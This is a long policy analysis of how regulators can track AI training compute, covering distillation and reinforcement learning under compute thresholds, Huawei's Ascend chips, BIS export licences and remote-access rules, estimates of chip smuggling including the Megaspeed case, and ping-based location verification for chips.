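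Epoch's data stop in August 2025, so they don't show the lag for the models of late 2026. A later Epoch AI estimate put open-weight models of all sizes about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, but most of the strongest open-weight models are far too big for one card. Epoch's researchers also warn that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The table's longest lag is for users' preferences, which fits that warning. Long answers also leave less memory for weights, because models that reason at length often write 20,000 tokens or more, which have to be stored.

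A gaming card that can run last year's best model could not have trained it. LG and the other developers trained these small models on clusters, where anyone monitoring might have noticed the training. The lag therefore measures how quickly a capability moves beyond hardware controls once someone has trained and published a small model.

Running models in data centres is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and co-authors, found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at about 13-fold a year, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described this decline as faster than for any other transformative technology. These inference prices partly reflect competition between sellers, as well as better chips and software. They don't directly show how fast the cost of training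 is falling.

### What counts as a training run?

Inference that takes little compute feeds back into training, because developers use finished models to train new ones. In distillation, they train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In an extreme example, *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning that a Google model had written. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP. In Epoch's table, the score on GPQA-Diamond rises from 47% to just under 60%, although part of the gain came from making the new model work longer on each question.

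No proposed compute threshold would cover a run of 10^19 FLOP, and setting one that low would be absurd. Yet the result depended on two much larger runs, at Alibaba and Google. A rule has to specify whether their compute counts towards the new model's total. If it does, a student's weekend project might count as a frontier run. If it doesn't, developers could use distillation to obtain a strong model while reporting little compute.

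Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. Most of the training described so far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, other software scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can use most of the compute. The developer can run it on different chips from those that update the weights, perhaps in another building.

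This stage matters to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, responded to a proposal that developers agree limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the article's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, with a lower loss, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

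Kaplan also feared that a cap on pretraining loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figures for Claude include the later stages of training, but not every developer may count them the same way.

A model can also gain ability after training ends if the user, or the company running it, lets it reason for longer or has it produce many answers and picks the best. Sastry and colleagues noted that many attempts by a small model can match fewer attempts by a large one. None of this adds to the computation counted as training, and a copy of a model with more chips to run on can achieve more than an identical copy with fewer.

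Serving customers, running experiments and other work now take up so much of a developer's hardware that a single training run hardly stands out. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the leading companies use a lot of compute to test training methods before they commit to a long run.

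A regulator who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic used would therefore know that it could train a very large model, but little about whether it had. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI began to estimate how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. These estimates are useful for following the industry, but they can't identify a particular training run.

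### Huawei's chips

BIS can't use American export controls to track chips that a Chinese company designs, has made in China and sells to Chinese customers, because nothing is exported from the United States and normally nobody applies for a licence. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C can do roughly three-quarters as much computation as an H100 in the same time.

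The Horinger site has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, Huawei or a customer could use it to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or a run the size of GPT-6 Astra in about 340 days. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that all the buildings work as one cluster and that Huawei's software keeps its chips as busy as NVIDIA's does. The site's capacity is also uncertain, and at the bottom of the estimated range the smaller run would take 81 days. Still, Horinger appears capable of training a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold that some American laws use, and it would not appear in any American export record.

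China is still far behind in total compute. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could in principle complete the GPT-6 Astra run in three and a half weeks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow only to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at about one twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the gap is much wider, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of NVIDIA's. These estimates may cover different years, but they differ enough to suggest that outsiders don't know Huawei's output well.

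A shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use is one of Huawei's main constraints. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as NVIDIA. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters that join 15,488 chips over optical links. The same shortage has led Huawei to put off selling the chips abroad, which keeps the problem mostly inside China for now.

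Chinese developers are still moving to domestic hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to test that claim. If the chips were as fast as the 910C, 50,000 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half months. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware by 2028, or even 2027.

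Export controls encourage Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend, which makes their training harder for American officials to track. When DeepSeek used H800s, NVIDIA, an American company, knew how many it had sold into China, and BIS could ask for the figures. Once a developer trains on Ascend chips, American officials have to rely on satellite pictures, intelligence and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

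## What do licences and reporting duties tell a regulator?

When a chip does need a licence, BIS learns about the sale mostly from the seller. Suppose an American exporter wants to send 8,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory and the same TPP. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. The cloud company could use them for one very large training run, or to run chatbots for hundreds of small clients. BIS would learn a lot about the sale, but not which of these uses the company chose.

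### One shipment, step by step

The exporter first files an application that lists the product, quantity and value, and names the buyer, any middlemen, the company that will receive the chips and the company that will use them. The application also describes the end use, but "commercial cloud services" would accurately describe either plan. For many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter also needs a statement about the end user and end use from the Chinese commerce ministry. BIS estimates that the basic form takes 29.7 minutes.

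The exporter also has to find out who owns the customer. A firm registered in Singapore faces the same restrictions as a Chinese one if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The exporter usually traces ownership through the customer's own papers, company registers and commercial databases, which is easy for a listed company but much harder for a chain of private holding companies.

If BIS grants the licence, the exporter may ship a set quantity to the named parties, normally over four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. When the chips leave, the exporter files a customs record with the licence number, so officials can compare the shipment with what they approved.

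After that, BIS receives much less information. The exporter must keep its records for five years, and BIS can ask for them or send officers to inspect the chips. In China, such visits need the Chinese government's cooperation. Elsewhere the main obstacle is BIS's budget, which has never covered many foreign checks. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, shows how long this process can take. According to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. Its agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police a month later.

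| Stage | What BIS learns | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Product, quantity, value, parties, stated use | That the stated use is the real one |
| Ownership check | Headquarters and ultimate parent | That nobody else controls the customer |
| Licence and shipment | How many chips left, when and for whom | That the customer keeps to the conditions |
| Later visit | Whether the chips are there that day | Everything between visits |

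Nobody in this chain has to tell BIS whether the customer is using the chips for training, which model it is training, how many FLOP the run will take, or when it starts. Even an honest answer might soon be out of date, since a cloud company can switch the same chips from inference to training overnight.

### The January 2026 rule on H200s for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for much more when the chips are H200s going to China. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and fell below two limits.

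| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 GB/s |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

AMD's chip is so close to the TPP limit, while still under it, that officials probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The B200 fails both tests, so the old presumption of denial still applies to it.

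Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The quantity exported to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. The cap still allows large exports. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, and about 306,000 chips of that speed would be enough to train GPT-6 Astra in 90 days.

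Before the chips leave, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to check that the chips' speed, memory and links match the application. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. The tests give BIS good evidence about the hardware, whereas in most other cases it has to rely on a datasheet.

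The part of the file about the customer matters more for tracking. The exporter must describe how the Shanghai company screens its clients and guards the building. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in, or owned from, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that would be nearly its whole client list. Military and intelligence users are not allowed access.

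One licence condition comes close to covering training. The exporter has to verify that the cloud company and its clients won't transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agrees. Read literally, this would bar a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model that it had trained on licensed H200s. But the condition concerns what happens to a finished model, and nobody has to report that such a model exists. If the developer published one anyway, BIS would have trouble proving which chips had trained it. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but it didn't name any.

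In late February 2026 NVIDIA told investors that the American government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers under the rule. The company had earned nothing from them so far, and it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Outsiders depend on statements like this because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

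### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026 the Shanghai company could avoid all of this by renting chips abroad. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So if BIS refused to let 8,000 H200s go to Shanghai, the company could still use the same number in Malaysia. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but BIS issued its own rule before the bill became law.

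The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this by keeping the control on the chips rather than redefining rental as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS says that if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, the duty to get a licence passes to its owner or operator. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports to them.

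The threshold converts into H100s, and then into FLOP for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, like this:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP. A customer who stayed at the limit for a year would reach 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. So the limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from quietly renting a frontier-scale cluster, but it still allows substantial training runs.

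BIS tried to stop operators from splitting a cluster on paper. Morrison Foerster explain that it counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Ten unconnected data centres could apparently each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without a licence, giving it 7,000 chips in total. The company would struggle to use them all for one training run without fast links between the sites.

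The rule does produce some new information. Overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries have to identify their end users, ABC News reported, and sellers have to look into their customers' ownership. BIS will see what they find when somebody applies for a licence. BIS wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but the threshold also covers a firm that rents 2,000 H100s only to run a finished chatbot.

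One exemption depends on what the chips compute. Data centres may provide any amount of compute to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a security threat. This spares a large and mostly harmless business from licensing, but recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. If a customer started training a language model on 5,000 exempt H100s, the operator would need a licence, but BIS would have few ways of noticing the change unless somebody could verify the workload.

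### Five more countries, and reports from American buyers

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The buyer's nationality doesn't affect whether a licence is needed, so a supplier needs one to ship to a Malaysian bank as well as to a landlord with a Chinese tenant. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

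Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if BIS gets reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports from the American-owned companies themselves. Morrison Foerster describe them as reports from whoever exports or transfers the chips. BIS could learn more from the buyers, because they know which chips they still have, while a seller knows only what it delivered. In either case the reports could cover a lot of chips, because American cloud companies own many of the region's large data centres. But they would cover only hardware, so an American company could train a model of any size at its data centre in Johor without reporting it.

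### What the industry objects to

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and their law firms have already listed the likely complaints. Operators with several sites may not know whether BIS will treat those sites as linked, and Morrison Foerster suggests that some consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Foreign-made products with little American content often fall outside American export rules, but under the new control foreign manufacturers lose that exemption for any server containing a covered chip.

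The complaint about earlier contracts seems the most serious. In the rule, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of existing data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster call these assertions "contestable". An operator that signed such a contract could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. If companies can't rely on BIS's published guidance, they have less reason to be open with the agency.

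Some criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and told BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written itself. BIS staff will have to interpret terms that other officials chose, though that doesn't make the threshold wrong.

### Earlier rules that asked about training

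For a little over a year, the American government required developers to report large training runs directly. President Biden imposed this duty in an executive order of October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report any planned or current training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

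The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in one data centre joined by fast links. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed, and the order didn't specify which speed to use. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to turn these duties into quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

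These duties applied even if no chip crossed a border. A developer in Texas had to report, although it needed no export licence. The duties were weak because the government relied on developers to report honestly. A record of who owned the large clusters would have helped it notice those that didn't. Export records could have served the same purpose abroad, but foreign developers didn't have to send reports that could be checked against them.

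In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have connected a named customer to a training run, which no export licence does. However, cloud companies would have had to judge a customer's model without necessarily being able to see it. The department apparently never made the proposal final.

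In October 2024 BIS introduced a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, and that the host government had to give assurances about security. Three months later BIS introduced a much larger system based on the same idea.

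Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* summarises the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement with new exceptions. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely in most cases, while China and other embargoed countries still faced refusal. BIS set quotas, measured in TPP, for the countries in between.

| Limit for the countries in between | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
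|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one company in a year, outside the quota | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A preapproved company's total in one country by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

To run such quotas, BIS would have had to keep count of the chips in more than a hundred countries. The quotas were meant to limit supply, but they would also have created something close to a world register of large chip purchases. NVIDIA called the rule a "regulatory morass", and several allied governments disliked being outside the favoured group. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, together with its control on model weights. The reports from American-owned buyers in five countries still provide a small part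 of the information that the register would have held.

### Does refusing a sale cost BIS information?

Some critics of chip controls argue that refusing licences leaves regulators knowing less about who has the chips. If BIS refuses the Shanghai company's 8,000 H200s, the company may buy smuggled ones or use Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS then loses the customer's name, the address and the list of remote users, and may lose them for the buyers it worries about most. NVIDIA has made a commercial version of this argument for years. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the export controls a failure and said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

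BIS's estimate of 100 extra applications a year gives the argument some support. The agency explained that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. Under a presumption of denial most don't apply, so BIS never receives the paperwork, including the buyer's client list.

But a buyer who is refused a licence probably can't replace the whole order elsewhere, because Huawei makes far less computing power than NVIDIA, and smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support. If the company ends up with 3,000 chips instead of 8,000, BIS knows less about its cluster, but the cluster is much smaller. A licence also doesn't stop the buyer from adding smuggled and domestic chips to the licensed ones, in which case BIS has records of only part of the buyer's hardware.

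Supporters of denial add that conditional sales give away the advantage the controls are meant to protect. When BIS issued the November rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The exchange can also be uneven. Under the January rule, China could receive half as many H200s as American customers have bought, and in return BIS would get certificates and client lists that leave out training. If the buyer breaks its promises, BIS can refuse further shipments but can't recover chips it has already let through.

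This reply seems stronger than the argument it answers, at least for chips that go to China. A regulator that allows chip sales in exchange for information should learn how the buyer uses the chips, but the January rule provides very little information about that. The case for allowing sales would be stronger if BIS required reports on large training runs and could check them.

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the operator can cut it off for lying, and inspectors can visit the site without asking Beijing. BIS said in November that it would review applications for such rentals case by case, but it still presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants to own the same chips there. If it approves some rentals on condition that the operator reports large jobs, it could learn more about Chinese training than it did before the rule. If it refuses nearly all of them, much of that work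 will probably move to data centres in China, where American officials can't question the operator. Even under close supervision, a customer can download the finished weights before anyone cuts off the account.

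## Can chips be followed after they are sold?

BIS's records show where a chip was supposed to go, but smugglers have diverted a great many chips elsewhere. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a CSET researcher, quotes an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch estimates that their combined compute equals that of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

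### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody has counted these chips, so Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways, from the chips that disappear from legal supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

The first estimate totals the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which involved about 157,000 chips with the combined compute of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024.

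The researchers then lowered the total, because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. If 130,000 H100s' worth of the reported chips reached China and investigators discover 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 160,000. If they discover 25%, it is 520,000, and if they discover 10%, it is 1.3 million. Epoch allowed for anything between 10% and 80%, with 25% as the middle value. These rates are an educated guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

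The second estimate is based on sales in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch borrowed its method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each, which gives a range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. CNAS (2025) also looked at online listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

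| Estimated chips smuggled (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | used the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch adopted part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, since customs services don't always classify goods the same way. Using Chinese government records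 and Southeast Asian trade data, Kondi (2026) found in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, that restricted chips were probably reaching China through university purchases and shipments via third countries.

Even the low end of Epoch's range for compute, 290,000 H100s, would be nearly enough to train GPT-6 Astra in 90 days. But smuggled chips are spread over many buyers, and reporters have mostly found dealers selling dozens or hundreds at a time. The national total is therefore weak evidence that any one developer has a large cluster of them.

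### What NVIDIA and the government didn't know about Megaspeed

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. When NVIDIA catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

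Megaspeed showed warning signs early on, according to a chronology in Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), much of which comes from the New York Times. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider, though it had no customers and no experience running data centres. It finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

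In June 2025 NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from NVIDIA's other customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but a supplier can sell chips to Aivres inside the United States without a licence because no export takes place. NVIDIA's list covered only its own sales, and by then the chips were passing through companies with different records and incentives.

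Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has changed his account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips in them, and that a "complicated and vast" supply chain had leaks. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

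Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but according to McGuire, Huang "could not, or would not" tell them. McGuire adds that investigators still have to work out, with NVIDIA and all its customers, how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia. So more than two years after the Commerce Department opened its inquiry, the public record doesn't contain a full count for this one importer. Huang has an obvious interest in saying he didn't know, but some ignorance is likely because NVIDIA often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller.

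### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Reuters found that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. These devices can help build a case against a suspect, but they aren't a practical way to follow hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

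A cheaper idea is to ask the chip itself. Satellite positioning is an unattractive way to do this, because it is comparatively easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. This is less precise, but much harder to falsify. A check of this kind, which engineers call ping-based location verification, could go as follows:

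1. The maker stores a secret key in the chip and gives the verifier a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since the number is new each time, nobody can pass the test by replaying an old answer.
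5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The last step relies on physics. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space, and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables take detours and routers add delays. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which has the least extra delay.

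Suppose a company has a licence to install chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in neighbouring Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

| Fastest reply | Maximum distance | What the server in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, perhaps in Johor |
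| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Johor on a slow connection, or in Shenzhen |

A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is not in a restricted country, but a slow reply proves very little. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location, because it has to be within range of all of them. The placement of the servers also matters. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China on its own only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds.

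A chip may fail to confirm its location because it has reached a smuggler, or because it is broken, switched off or on a network that its owner has isolated for security. In practice, the system would mostly give BIS a list of chips that had stopped confirming their location, and inspectors would have to find out why. That list would still help, because if Megaspeed's chips had been required to confirm their location every month, 50,000 missing confirmations would have been hard to overlook.

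IAPS concluded that chip designers could add a location check through software alone, and that this would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A separate, unsigned paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors and puts the median error in a chip's estimated location at under 100 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

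### How the alternatives compare

The most thorough comparison so far is a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, which Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. They assessed whether each of five families of methods was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the site | Meets all four criteria |
| Inspection by mail | Not secure enough |
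| Inspection by video | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management software | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by satellite or by the networks a chip connects to | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by timing replies | Meets all four criteria |

(The last two rows belong to one family.) Some of the methods that failed on security also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then compared the two methods that passed. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect in each one. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. A simulation depends on its assumptions, and no government has run such a system at scale, so the result can't show how many smuggled chips BIS would find. But the ranking is fairly convincing because it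 held in every scenario, and it makes sense because sending a message costs almost nothing compared with sending an inspector to Malaysia.

CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. It would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. It also puts the accuracy of timed replies at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and notes that the method can't show who is using a chip.

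### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as covering everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090, which, read literally, would include the RTX 5090. The bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

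The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether smugglers have diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, and could settle for periodic inspections or statements from the companies themselves instead of timed replies.

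That leaves the department a lot to decide. Statements from companies would presumably fail CSET's security test, since a dishonest buyer could lie. Rehman points out that if inspections are only "periodic", a company can prepare for them by moving things in or out. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

In early December the bill's prospects looked good. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by 8 December the House text included the Chip Security Act and two other chip export measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. If the one-year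 deadline survives, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

### NVIDIA's own tracking tool

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 as an optional service, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

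NVIDIA hasn't said when its location-tracking requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a customer that refuses. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a system that locates chips using data from the servers and the delay in their communications. The tool also relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that only NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this. If so, the H100 and H200, which are still powerful, are left out.

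The requirement would have applied to Megaspeed and might have revealed the gap between its purchases and its data centres much earlier. It would be less effective against a front company that doesn't call itself a cloud provider. It also leaves NVIDIA to check its own customers, although BIS can audit the results.

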